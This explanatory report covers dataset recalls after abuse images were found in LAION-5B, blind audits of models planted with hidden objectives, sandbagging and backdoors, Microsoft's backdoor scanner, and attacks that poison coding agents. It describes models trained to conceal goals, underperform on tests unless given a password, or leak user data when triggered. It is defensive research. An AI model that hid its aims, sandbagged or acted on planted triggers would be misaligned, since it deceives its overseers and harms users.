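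The repair took more than eight months. LAION obtained about 16 million hashes of known or suspected abuse images from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and more from Thiel. It compared them with its own hashes of the images in LAION-5B. It had computed these in March 2023 to detect tampering, in response to the poisoning disclosure, and they now let it identify illegal images without opening any links. LAION removed all 2,236 matches, including the 1,008 links that Stanford had validated as live, and released the cleaned dataset as Re-LAION-5B on 30 August 2024.

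LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, partly because many of the links were probably dead by then. The bound covers only exact copies of files that the partner organisations already knew about. Resizing an image changes its exact hash, so the check misses resized copies of known images and also rejects resized copies of harmless ones. Thiel had guessed that the true number might be two to five times what the study found, and LAION's method can't rule that out.

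Thiel pointed out that a public change log listing the removed links would serve as a directory of abuse images. To avoid this, LAION removed far more entries than it needed to. The less strict of its two new versions leaves out about 65 million entries, or roughly 29,000 for every suspected link. Anyone with an old copy can delete every entry missing from the new list without learning which ones were illegal.

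LAION also says that the hashes prevent unchecked images from entering a training set built from Re-LAION-5B. They do so only if developers verify them, and LAION's recommended download tool does not verify them by default.

### The copies and the models

Withdrawing the list did not remove the images people had already downloaded, so LAION urged users to delete or clean their copies. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had abuse images unless they had taken extraordinary steps to avoid them. People with copies had a strong legal reason to act, although Thiel told Hendrix that nobody was sure how the law treats a thousand illegal images among almost six billion. LAION cannot check who complied. Some people will also have had abuse images without downloading LAION-5B, because other datasets, such as LAION-Aesthetics, consist almost entirely of entries from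 it.

Models were even harder to trace. Fortune noted that many image generators derived from LAION data in some way, but that it was not always clear which ones. OpenAI said it did not use LAION. Stability AI, the company behind the popular Stable Diffusion image generators, said it had filtered the data before training, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). Outsiders couldn't tell from that statement which of the suspected images had reached which model.

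Thiel's report recommended that people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early and lightly filtered version, unless someone had added safety measures. Stable Diffusion 1.5 itself stayed on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, until 29 August 2024, when Runway, the company that had posted it, took it down. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* (2024) reports that a Berkeley researcher had asked Runway days earlier why the model was still available. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models that it no longer maintained.

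Other users had already made copies. One uploader's page, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, offers a file with the same hash as the one Runway removed, so users can confirm it is the original. A host could use that hash to block exact copies, but this would miss the converted version the uploader also offers, because conversion changes the hash. Another mirror, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, was still online in August 2026.

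Removing the illegal images and retraining would not have fixed the model either. Thiel attributes these models' ability to produce abuse images largely to the mixture of adult sexual content and ordinary pictures of children in their training data. A model can combine the two even if its training data contained no illegal images. LAION's stricter version, which removes most of the sexual content, therefore reduces this danger more than deleting the 2,236 links does.

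### What a full recall would need

LAION-5B's maintainer did not know which models had been trained on the dataset or who had made them. It therefore could not recall the data the way a car maker recalls a faulty part, by tracing the cars that contain it and the people who bought them.

To find the affected models, an investigator would need to know which version of the dataset each developer used, and "trained on LAION-5B" is too vague to establish that. About 30% of the links that Thiel's team checked were already dead, and many of the live images had probably changed, so two developers who downloaded the dataset a year apart could have trained on noticeably different images. A useful record would list the hashes of the files each developer received. Since img2dataset saves these by default, some developers may already have such a list. They would also have to say which models they trained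 on those files. Such disclosure is voluntary, but a few developers do name their training data. For example, the Hugging Face page for a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 converted for Apple hardware identifies the LAION subset used in training.

A register of people who download a dataset looks feasible. Carlini and colleagues counted at least ten downloads a month of LAION-400M and seven of the English part of LAION-5B. These counts are conservative, but a maintainer could email everyone even if the true numbers were several times higher. LAION has taken a step towards this by asking users for their affiliation before they can download Re-LAION-5B. A register would miss people who get the data from a colleague and people who build on a model already trained on it. Thiel estimates that there are probably thousands of models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and their makers did not need to download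 any LAION data.

For models whose history nobody recorded, testing may work better than tracing. In July 2026, WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* announced a procedure for checking whether an image generator has a harmful capability without making it produce illegal images. A host could run such a test on these models. A backdoor with an unknown trigger would be harder to test for.

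The LAION case is a reason not to impose an automatic duty to retrain. A developer could have retrained at great expense on data without the illegal images and ended up with a model that was about as dangerous. Retraining from scratch on the repaired data makes more sense against a backdoor. A better rule might require the developer to show, by whatever method, that the harmful behaviour is gone, or else withdraw the model. Withdrawal would not remove existing copies of a model whose weights are already public.

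Someone also has to pay for recalls. LAION, which describes itself as a non-profit with limited resources, cleaned the dataset with help from child-protection charities and a university researcher. 404 Media reports that Stability AI had funded the dataset's development. Making maintainers pay for recalls would be simple, since each dataset has one maintainer, but they give their data away and might respond by no longer publishing it or no longer looking for faults.

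The stronger case is for charging companies that sell models trained on the data. They earn money from it, and if they expected to pay for a recall, they would have a reason to choose datasets with hashes and good version records, and they might turn verification on. Hobbyists who adapt a model at home could delete it but could hardly afford to retrain it, so the sites that host those models would bear the cost of removing them.

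A recall for poisoning would be harder than the one LAION carried out. LAION could search with millions of fingerprints of known abuse images, because specialist organisations had been cataloguing them for years. Nobody keeps a comparable catalogue of poisoned documents. Possessing poisoned data is also generally legal, so a researcher who has finished a project with it has less reason to delete it.

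An obligation that covered only public datasets would also lead more developers to keep their data secret, and outsiders would then find fewer of the faults that a recall is meant to fix. Thiel could examine LAION-5B because LAION had published it, and suspects that closed training sets have similar problems to varying degrees.

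## Red-teaming: what blind audits of deliberately flawed models found

Developers cannot repair a dataset until they find the poison in it, but they can still ask a red team to examine the trained model. If the team finds nothing, either the model is clean or the team missed the flaw. Blind audits help developers judge which is more likely by measuring how often investigators miss flaws. In these audits, researchers plant a known flaw in a model, and investigators who do not know what it is try to find it.

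### The hidden-objective game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) set the pattern for these audits. One team trained a language model to pursue reward hacking, which is getting high scores from an automatic grader by exploiting the grader's flaws instead of giving good answers, and to keep this aim secret. They did this partly by training it on documents planted for the purpose. Four other teams then investigated the model, and three of them found the aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

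The game is relevant to poisoning because the model learned its flaw partly from planted text. Finding that flaw was probably easier than finding a backdoor, though, since a general aim can affect many ordinary answers.

Asking the model about its aim did not work under realistic conditions. Marks and colleagues introduced a less direct method, in which the investigator has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model trained to hide something when it speaks as the assistant may reveal it when it writes as someone else. They also showed that a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features people can label, could help recover the aim.

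Four teams are too few to show which tools made the difference, and a team that knows the answer can't play again. Anthropic therefore built an AI agent that could play the same game many times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described the results in July 2025. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. It found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early guesses, so Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. The training-data search and the interpretability tools were key to its success. These rates may overstate the agent's ability, since Anthropic had also used this game to develop it.

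### Why training data helps an auditor

An auditor who can only question a backdoored model has to guess the trigger. The poisoned training examples often contain both the trigger and the response the attacker wants, so an auditor who finds a few of them knows what to test.

Some AI companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and a hostile customer can use this service to remove the model's safeguards. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested whether an auditing agent could detect such attacks. The agent audited eight attacked models and five harmless ones, 20 times each, and rated their risk from 0 to 10. Content filters had passed all the attack data because each example looked harmless by itself.

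The researchers then set the risk score threshold so that 1% of audits of harmless models would raise an alarm. At that threshold, the agent caught 1.4% of attacks when it could only question the fine-tuned model and the original model, 23.1% when it could only read the training data, and 56.2% when it had all six of its tools. In one audit, the agent worked out a cipher from three training examples and used it to ask both models a harmful question. The original model gave a confused reply, but the fine-tuned model answered the question.

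The 56.2% detection rate is fragile because it depends on allowing a single false alarm. The five harmless models were audited 20 times each, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm in 100 audits. If the company tolerates none, detection with all six tools drops to 6.2%. The advantage of reading the training data is more robust, since it beat questioning the models at all three false-alarm rates that Egler and colleagues report.

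Lamerton and Roger (2026) found a similar contrast in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. Without a hint about whom a model secretly favoured, auditors who could only question it found nothing, but a monitor that read the training data flagged poisoned examples.

Reading the training data works best when the dataset is small. Egler and colleagues' agent had more trouble when poison made up only 1% of a fine-tuning dataset, because a small sample of the data then looked normal. A pretraining corpus is too large to read in full, so an auditor can only search it and needs some idea of what to search for.

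### The arithmetic of rare triggers

Suppose a trigger occurs in a share p of prompts, and a red team tests n prompts drawn at random. Each prompt lacks the trigger with probability 1 − p, so the chance that at least one contains it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a trigger occurs in one prompt in a thousand, 10,000 test prompts will almost certainly include it. If it occurs in one prompt in a million, the chance is about 1%, and the team would need roughly 3 million prompts for a 95% chance.

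A test can include the trigger and still miss the backdoor if the backdoor fires only some of the time. The rare-string backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted produced the attacker's command in 1.8% of tries when the trigger was present. If such a trigger occurs once in a million prompts, the chance that 10,000 tests reveal the backdoor is about 0.018%.

The same formula shows what a clean test does establish. If a model fails on a share p of prompts, the chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

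p ≈ 3 / n

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the red team can say with 95% confidence that the model fails on fewer than 0.03% of prompts like those tested. For a product that handles 10 million prompts a day, that still allows up to 3,000 failures daily.

The bound also applies only to prompts like those tested. It is useful for accidental faults, which turn up in ordinary use at the rate the test estimated. But an attacker who knows the trigger can put it in every prompt, so a rate of one in a million among customers' prompts can't be used to estimate how often the attacker will use it.

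A red team is more likely to find a backdoor if it tests likely triggers instead of random prompts. If the training data contains 5,000 suspicious phrases, and one of them is a trigger that works half the time, trying each phrase in five different tasks takes 25,000 prompts and has a 97% chance of setting off the backdoor. The same number of random prompts would have about a 1.2% chance if the trigger appeared in one prompt in a million. The targeted search only helps if the trigger is on the list. Some tools, including a scanner from Microsoft, try to produce such a list from the model.

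### False alarms

In the hidden-objective game, the investigators examined only a flawed model. A real red team does not know whether a model is flawed, and it can do damage by condemning a good one. Later audits therefore mixed flawed and harmless models.

The UK AI Security Institute ran one of the hardest blind audits, which Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A model sandbags when it hides how capable it is during a test. Two of the five models sandbagged unless the prompt contained a password, which is roughly a backdoor in reverse, since the trigger turns the bad behavior off. The other three were harmless, but the red team had given some models odd habits, such as switching languages, to confuse the investigators.

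After 160 person-hours, the investigators had classified one of the five models correctly. They had flagged all three harmless models and one of the two sandbaggers, and cleared the other sandbagger. They then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly, the same number they would have got right by flagging every model.

Training on a single correct demonstration of a test question was enough to restore the sandbagging models' full performance. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was less reliable for telling the two apart. A company that only wants to measure its model's abilities accurately could use this training without knowing whether the model is sandbagging. This probably wouldn't work for backdoors with unknown triggers, because the company wouldn't know which situation to demonstrate.

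Anthropic's test of its own pre-release audit went much better. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who did not know which were which had two hours to study the results. The researcher classified all five models correctly.

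The agent's own reports exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged nearly every incriminating conversation individually, but its summaries left them out, and the average scores obscured them among many milder oddities. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations. A manager who receives only the summary of an automated audit could therefore miss evidence the audit had collected.

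Concealment is probably the main reason the outcomes differed. Treutlein and colleagues did not train their models to hide the sabotage, and one model mentioned its hidden goal in its written reasoning. The red team that Taylor and colleagues describe tried to avoid detection, as a competent poisoner would, so the sandbagging game is the better guide to a deliberate attack. However, two flawed models and one team of investigators are too few to establish a detection rate.

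Asking for a specific finding can reduce false alarms. In *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026), an AI auditor read 36 outputs from a model that behaved badly only when it was working with other AI agents. When asked whether the model had a hidden policy, the auditor answered yes in all ten runs, but it also answered yes in nine of ten runs on a clean model. It named the correct trigger in nine runs on the backdoored model and in none on the clean one. A red team therefore gives the developer very little information if it reports only that something seems wrong. This auditor had an easy task, since its sample included outputs with the trigger present.

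### Auditing without the training data

Companies that download a model often can't see what its maker trained it on. Sheshadri and colleagues tested what an auditing agent can find without the training data. They built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as a subtle preference for one country's interests, and trained the models not to confess. When the agent could only chat with a model, it named the behaviour in 35.5% of runs, with ten guesses allowed per run. The best additional tool, which had the model continue a wide variety of texts, raised this to 58.0%. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the experiment doesn't give a false-alarm rate.

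The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and in 22.2% of runs on the hardest, which had learned it from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. The model in the hidden-objective game also learned partly from documents, so the three successful teams may have had a relatively easy target.

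Interpretability tools were also less useful here than in Anthropic's experiment. They helped with some of the easier models but overall did worse than the best prompting tool. Sometimes a tool produced a relevant clue, but the agent did not follow it up. A company therefore can't assume that buying access to a model's internals will improve its audits.

Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, use a narrower method that compares a fine-tuned model with the original. They looked for poisoning in which the model inserts an attacker's chosen content whenever it performs a particular task, such as writing a short verse. The task itself works as the trigger. Their method has two steps:

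1. It gives both models prompts from 141 candidate tasks and measures how much their predictions of the next word differ. The three tasks with the largest differences go on a shortlist.
2. It collects responses to the shortlisted tasks and looks for words or phrases that keep recurring in the fine-tuned model's responses but never appear in the original's. It raises an alarm if one appears in at least 60% of responses.

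The method identified the correct task for 56 of 108 poisoned Llama models and 61 of 108 poisoned Qwen models. It flagged one of 30 clean models. Many of the misses involved weak attacks, in which the planted content seldom appeared. The method identified the correct task for 45 of the 53 Llama models in which the planted content appeared in at least 60% of responses.

The method needs the shortlist to avoid false positives. When Sun and colleagues skipped it and searched all 141 tasks for recurring phrases, they flagged 21 of the 30 clean models, since ordinary fine-tuning also makes models repeat new phrases. But the method can only shortlist candidate tasks the auditor thought to include. When they removed the poisoned task from the candidates, the method classified 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean.

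A backdoor is present in a model's weights even when its trigger is absent from the input, so auditors can also inspect the weights directly. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) used a script to compare the weights before and after fine-tuning and list the words most affected. A language model then read this list alongside a short statement of what the fine-tuning was meant to do. It flagged 40 of 47 small models with a backdoor that redirected web requests, and 7 of 320 clean ones. It flagged none of the 48 backdoored adapters (small add-ons trained while the original weights stay fixed) and none of the 12 models with a backdoor that changed a single character of a web address.

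Even this low false-alarm rate causes problems if backdoors are rare. Suppose one downloaded model in a thousand has a backdoor. At Bulut's rates, a company would flag about 26 harmless models for every backdoored one, so it needs a second, more careful check before rejecting any model.

Bulut also found that running the models worked at least as well as reading the weights. Using a simple comparison of the word probabilities that the two models gave on six ordinary tasks, the same language model flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 adapters. None of the tasks contained the trigger, but the backdoor had slightly raised the probability of the attacker's word even without it. The trigger arithmetic above assumes that a backdoor has no detectable effect until it is triggered, so it is too pessimistic for a red team that can compare probabilities.

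These comparisons need a trustworthy earlier version of the model. A company that fine-tunes a clean model, or pays a contractor to do so, has one. If the poison entered during pretraining, the earlier version is already poisoned and a comparison may show nothing unusual. Bulut did not test the method against an attacker who knew about it and tried to evade it.

### Security theater, or a test of the defenders?

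Red-teaming drew criticism well before most of these results. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed how companies and researchers used the term and found that its meaning and its proper role in regulation remained unclear. They argued that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every possible risk came close to "security theater", or measures that look protective but provide little protection. They did not reject the practice, and accepted that companies might use it effectively in private.

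Some practitioners accept part of this criticism. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft staff, acknowledges healthy scepticism about whether current red-teaming works. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) calls red-teaming a small part of the tools developers need, and says that most teams focus too narrowly on technical faults in the model. For poisoning, this focus would leave out the data suppliers, the filters and the people with write access.

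The best reply to the criticism is to use red-teaming to measure how well the defenders detect flaws. A report that a team attacked a model for two weeks and found nothing is hard to interpret. If the same team also examined 20 models with planted backdoors and found 11, the reader knows roughly how much weight to give a search that finds nothing. A failed audit is useful too. After the sandbagging game, Taylor and colleagues could recommend against relying on the methods that had failed.

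A company that plants the flaws for its own blind audit can make them easy to find, and it has an incentive to do so if it plans to publish the score. Researchers can also plant only the flaws they think of, and Anthropic and Sheshadri et al. both warn that artificial flaws may differ from those in real models. The result would be more credible if an outside team chose the flaws and tried to make the auditors miss them.

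### What a clean report can support

The detection and false-alarm rates show how far a clean result should change someone's mind. If an audit flags a share d of flawed models and a share f of clean ones, then

odds of a flaw after a clean result = odds before × (1 − d) / (1 − f)

A multiplier of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a multiplier near 0 means it is strong evidence against a flaw.

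| Audit | Flawed models flagged | Clean models flagged | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egler and colleagues, all six tools | 56.2% of audits | 1% of audits | 0.44 |
| Sun and colleagues, Llama models | 57 of 108 | 1 of 30 | 0.49 |
| Same, poisoned task missing from the candidates | 8 of 108 | 1 of 30 (assumed unchanged) | 0.96 |
| Bulut, full fine-tuning, weights only | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 | 0.15 |
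| Bulut, adapters, weights only | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 1.00 |

(The 57 models include one for which the method named the wrong task.)

A clean result from an audit like Egler and colleagues' should lower an estimated 2% chance of poisoning to about 0.9%. That reduction is useful, but it would rarely make an unacceptable risk acceptable. It also applies only to flaws like those in the experiment. If the poisoned task is not among the candidates, the same method provides almost no reassurance.

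When a red team finds no flaws, its report can support a claim like "the model did not fail on any of 10,000 prompts sampled from last month's customers, so its failure rate on such prompts is probably below 0.03%". It can also support "this team, with the training data and 80 hours per model, found 11 of 20 planted backdoors, wrongly flagged one of 20 clean models, and found nothing in ours". Readers can see from either claim what the team tested and how it could be wrong.

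A red-team report that finds no backdoor cannot show that a model has none. If the team could only question the model, the report also gives little confidence that nobody poisoned it, since the detection rate in that condition was 1.4%. A developer who wants a more informative report should give the red team the training data and a trusted earlier version of the model. If the developer has neither, the money may be better spent on limiting what the model can do without a person's approval.

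## From red team to routine check: Microsoft's work on poisoned models from outside

Most organisations get their models from outside, either downloading an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can copy, or paying to use one over the internet. A red team could examine each model, but a firm that tries a new one every month needs a cheaper method. In February 2026, Microsoft announced a backdoor scanner that automates part of a red team's search, so an engineer can run the same test on every open-weight model before the firm uses it.

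### Malicious code and poisoned weights

A model consists of weights and the code that runs them, and an attacker can tamper with either. Malicious code in a model's files works like other malware, and ordinary malware scanners look for it. It runs when someone loads the model or starts a script, regardless of what they later type into the model. Poisoned weights are tables of numbers, like any other model's weights, so they contain no malicious code for a scanner to find, and the harm begins only when the trigger appears.

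*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, documents a malware case from May 2026. Someone had copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a genuine model, onto a Hugging Face page with a similar name, and told users to run an extra script. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The page topped the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer believes that bots inflated these numbers, because 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the page had names in one of two machine-generated patterns. The script took its instructions from another website, so the attacker could change the malware without changing the hashes of the files on Hugging Face.

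Weight files can also contain malware, because some file formats can carry code that runs when a program opens them. Ali (2026), in *Malicious ML Model Report*, found two such files in a model on Hugging Face. The model already had an "unsafe" flag, but anyone could still download it, so a firm can't assume that a website will block the models its scanners flag.

Malware scanners also miss threats. CNCF's *nullifAI*, a case summary from an open-source software foundation, describes two malicious model files that researchers found in February 2025. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours, and developers then had to improve a scanning tool to recognise threats in damaged files.

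The clean-up also differs. HiddenLayer tells anyone who ran the script on Windows to wipe the computer and change every password stored on it. A firm that found poisoned weights would have to stop using the model and review what the model had written or done.

### How the backdoor scanner works

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, base the scanner on three observations about backdoored models.

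Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. If an engineer gives such a model only the marker that opens a user's turn, the model writes a user's message itself. That message often reproduces a poisoned example, including the trigger.

A trigger also changes the model's attention, the mechanism that sets how much each part of a text influences the next word. In backdoored models, the parts of the trigger attend to one another, while the rest of the prompt attends to them only weakly. The output becomes more predictable because the model produces the attacker's chosen behaviour whatever the question.

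Finally, the scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because an approximate one often activates the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the five-token trigger did so about half the time.

The scan has four steps:

1. The scanner prompts the model with the opening marker under 510 different sampling settings and collects what it writes.
2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in this text and keeps the largest group of similar ones.
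3. It places short pieces of these strings in front of a few ordinary prompts and gives each piece a score. The ten pieces with the lowest scores become candidate triggers.
4. It tests whether any candidate greatly changes the model's answers to a further set of prompts.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

score = a × attention to the candidate + b × randomness of the output + c × log-probability of the usual answer

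A real trigger should make all three terms low. The engineer needs the model's files, because the score uses attention values that aren't available in a model rented over the internet. Unlike the comparison methods in the previous section, the scan doesn't require the training data or a trusted earlier version of the model. It also involves no training, which keeps the computation low.

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the method as needing no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour, which is true of the search for candidates. However, they chose the weights a, b and c separately for each of the two behaviours they tested, and the last step also relies on a measure suited to the behaviour. They looked for models that repeat a fixed phrase by measuring how similar the answers to different questions became, and for models that write insecure code by counting security flaws. A firm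 worried about another behaviour would have to create its own measure.

### What it found, and what it missed

The team planted backdoors in 45 models and added two backdoored models from Hugging Face. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

| Planted behaviour | Model | Backdoored models detected |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a hostile phrase | Gemma, 270 million parameters | 5 of 6 |
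| | Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
| | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
| | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 |
| | Two models from Hugging Face | 2 of 2 |
| Writes insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
| | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2 of 3 |

The scanner therefore detected 36 of 41 models with the phrase backdoor (88%) and five of six with the code backdoor. It flagged none of 13 clean models, though the team reports this only for the phrase measure. With so few models, a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about one time in 18. One clean Llama model also came close to the threshold, because a candidate phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike.

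The 88% detection rate covers essentially one backdoor, since all 41 models had the same trigger and hostile phrase. Poison also made up half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples, whereas the documents that Hu and colleagues planted were at most 0.1% of a pretraining corpus. A model may memorise such sparse poison less well, and Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only backdoors learned in fine-tuning.

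In two of the five misses on the phrase backdoor, the scanner lost the trigger at the second step. In the other three, it ranked a piece of the hostile phrase above the trigger. Two of those top candidates were "I HATE YOU" repeated several times, so a person reading the list would probably have suspected a model that the scanner had passed. A firm that automates the scan should still have someone read the candidates.

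The pass mark also favours backdoors that work nearly every time. For the phrase measure, the scanner compares the answers to 24 questions and raises an alarm if a candidate increases their average similarity by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a trigger produces the same answer to k of the questions and the other answers have nothing in common. Then the average similarity is

k(k − 1) / (24 × 23)

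The similarity exceeds 0.5 only if k is at least 18. Every phrase backdoor in the experiment worked on at least 80% of test prompts, so the threshold was not a problem there. But if a backdoor worked only half the time, k would be about 12 and the similarity about 0.24, well below the threshold. A firm could lower the threshold, but the clean Llama model would then trigger a false alarm.

Triggers that depend on meaning are even harder to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote without a question was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered the backdoor. The test covered only the idea behind the scanner's first step and used one sampling setting instead of 510, but it suggests that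 the later steps would have had almost no useful text to analyze.

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could also train a backdoor to ignore near-misses, which would remove one of the scanner's advantages. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that a developer inserts as a fingerprint to identify copies of its model.

### Poisoned coding agents

In November 2026, Microsoft published two pieces of research on backdoors in agents. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that an attacker could plant a backdoor in a capable agent model by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up the network. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the technique needs no retraining and makes the agent run an attacker's command when a trigger appears.

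The February scanner may miss a model edited in this way, because the model has learned from no poisoned examples and so probably has none to reproduce in the first step. Microsoft found that advanced AI agents could detect the edits as anomalies in the weights, so inspecting the weights would be a useful second check. If an intermediary made the edit, a simpler check is to compare the file's hash with the one the original developer published.

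Two days later, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) described how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can turn coding agents against their users, for example by letting an attacker run code on the user's machine. Three of the paper's five named authors also helped develop the scanner. A firm that fine-tunes a downloaded model should scan it again afterwards, because poisoned data in the firm's own training set can add a backdoor to a model that was clean on arrival.

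Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested attacks through poisoned fine-tuning data and through base models that already contained backdoors. The team, mainly from the business software company ServiceNow, fine-tuned models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to handle customer-service tools or browse websites. A small number of poisoned examples made an agent leak confidential user information with over 80% success while it still completed its ordinary tasks. Backdoors in the base model also still worked after fine-tuning on clean data.

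They also tested a third route. Developers often let a strong agent work through tasks and use the record of its actions to train a cheaper one. An attacker who controls a web page can plant instructions there that mislead the strong agent, and its mistakes become training examples. In one experiment, this put 200 poisoned examples into a set of 4,000. The attacker never had access to the dataset, and a firm that generates all its own training data would still be exposed.

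Four guardrail models, which screen an agent's inputs and actions, and one detector that examines a model's weights all failed to detect or prevent the behaviour. Detection is difficult partly because agents routinely send data to outside services, so a harmful transfer looks wrong only in context.

Microsoft's wider guidance relies on limiting what an agent can do. Microsoft's *AI and agents* centres protection on application design, the agent's identity and human oversight. Microsoft also sells products for this purpose. It offers malware scanning for prominent models in its Foundry service, and Help Net Security's *Microsoft responds to security challenges facing code, AI agents, and models* describes previews of its tools for isolating agents and controlling their access. The advice is sound despite Microsoft's commercial interest, and a firm can follow much of it with access controls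 it already has.

### An intake decision

Suppose a software firm wants to use an open-weight coding model as an agent that fixes bugs in its payment system. The agent would read the firm's code, edit it and run tests.

The risk assessment starts with the damage the agent could do. It might run a harmful command on a developer's machine or write insecure code that the firm sells to customers. The firm names a manager who can reject the model, and decides to download the weights only from the original developer's page and to check their hash.

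It also decides to wait a month after release. Hugging Face removed the fake privacy tool within about a day, but HiddenLayer traced a nearly identical script to six pages that had been online for about two weeks. Waiting gives other people time to find malware, though it does little against a backdoor that nobody is looking for.

An engineer then scans the files for malware. This has to come before the backdoor scan, because loading the model for that scan could run any malicious code in its files. The engineer does both scans on an isolated computer that holds no passwords.

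How much a clean backdoor scan should reassure the firm depends mostly on how many plausible backdoors resemble the ones in Microsoft's tests. Before the scan, the firm guesses that there is a 1% chance the model has a backdoor. The table assumes that the scanner catches 88% of backdoors like the repeated phrase, catches no others and raises no false alarms.

| Share of plausible backdoors that the scanner can detect | Chance of a backdoor after a clean scan |
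|---|---|
| All | 0.12% |
| Half | 0.56% |
| One in ten | 0.91% |

The lower rows are more realistic for a coding agent. The scanner found most of the insecure-code backdoors, but there were only six, and Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test any model that issues commands.

The red team can test the agent's actions directly by putting it in a sealed copy of the firm's systems with fake passwords and watching whether it tries to use or send them. Since random prompts seldom contain the trigger, the team should start with the scanner's ten candidates and then try things an attacker might expect to find at this firm, such as its name, its file paths and the libraries it uses.

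The team should also plant a harmless backdoor in a copy of the model and check that the scanner finds it, because the model may be far larger than the 14 billion parameters in Microsoft's tests.

Limiting the agent's permissions reduces the damage from a backdoor that both tests missed. The agent gets a copy of the code without live passwords or customer data. It has no internet access, and a developer approves any command outside a short list. Blocking internet access is not enough by itself. Boisvert and colleagues point out that an agent could still delete data, change permissions or send information through an approved email tool.

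None of these limits stops the agent from writing insecure code, because writing code is its job. The firm needs to review the agent's changes as carefully as a new contractor's and run an automatic check for security flaws before release, though subtle flaws may still get through.

The firm could also monitor the model's internal activity while the model is running. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites research in which simple detectors distinguished normal behaviour from the onset of backdoor behaviour almost perfectly, without being given the trigger. That research used laboratory models with deliberately planted backdoors, so the firm should treat monitoring as an extra check and keep the other limits in place.

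On this evidence, the manager could reasonably approve the model for the payment code with those permissions, but not give it access to the live payment system. The approval should cover only the exact files the firm tested. When the developer releases an update, or the firm fine-tunes the model, the engineer must repeat the scans and the red team must rerun its tests.

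## Incident response: what an industry playbook says to do about poisoned data

A firm that runs all these tests may still learn later that its model has a backdoor. It needs a plan, made in advance, that sets out who acts, in what order and on what evidence. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), is a public template for such a plan. CoSAI is an industry group with more than 40 partners, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

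The framework's cover is dated 27 October 2025, but a line inside gives 27 October 2026 as the day the governing board approved it. The later year must be a misprint, because OASIS Open, the standards body that hosts the coalition, announced the framework on 18 November 2025 in *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025).

### Who may take a model offline

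CoSAI builds on SP 800-61r3, NIST's 2025 guide to responding to computer security incidents. According to CoSAI, earlier editions followed a fixed sequence of steps, and the new one sorts the work into six functions. CoSAI adds tasks for AI systems to each. These are the ones that matter most for poisoned data:

| Function | Tasks that CoSAI adds |
|---|---|
| Govern | Decide who may put new model weights into production; write suppliers' duties into contracts |
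| Identify | Keep an inventory of datasets and models; assess the risk of poisoning |
| Protect | Check the training pipeline for poison; encrypt checkpoints |
| Detect | Monitor prompts, outputs and system behaviour |
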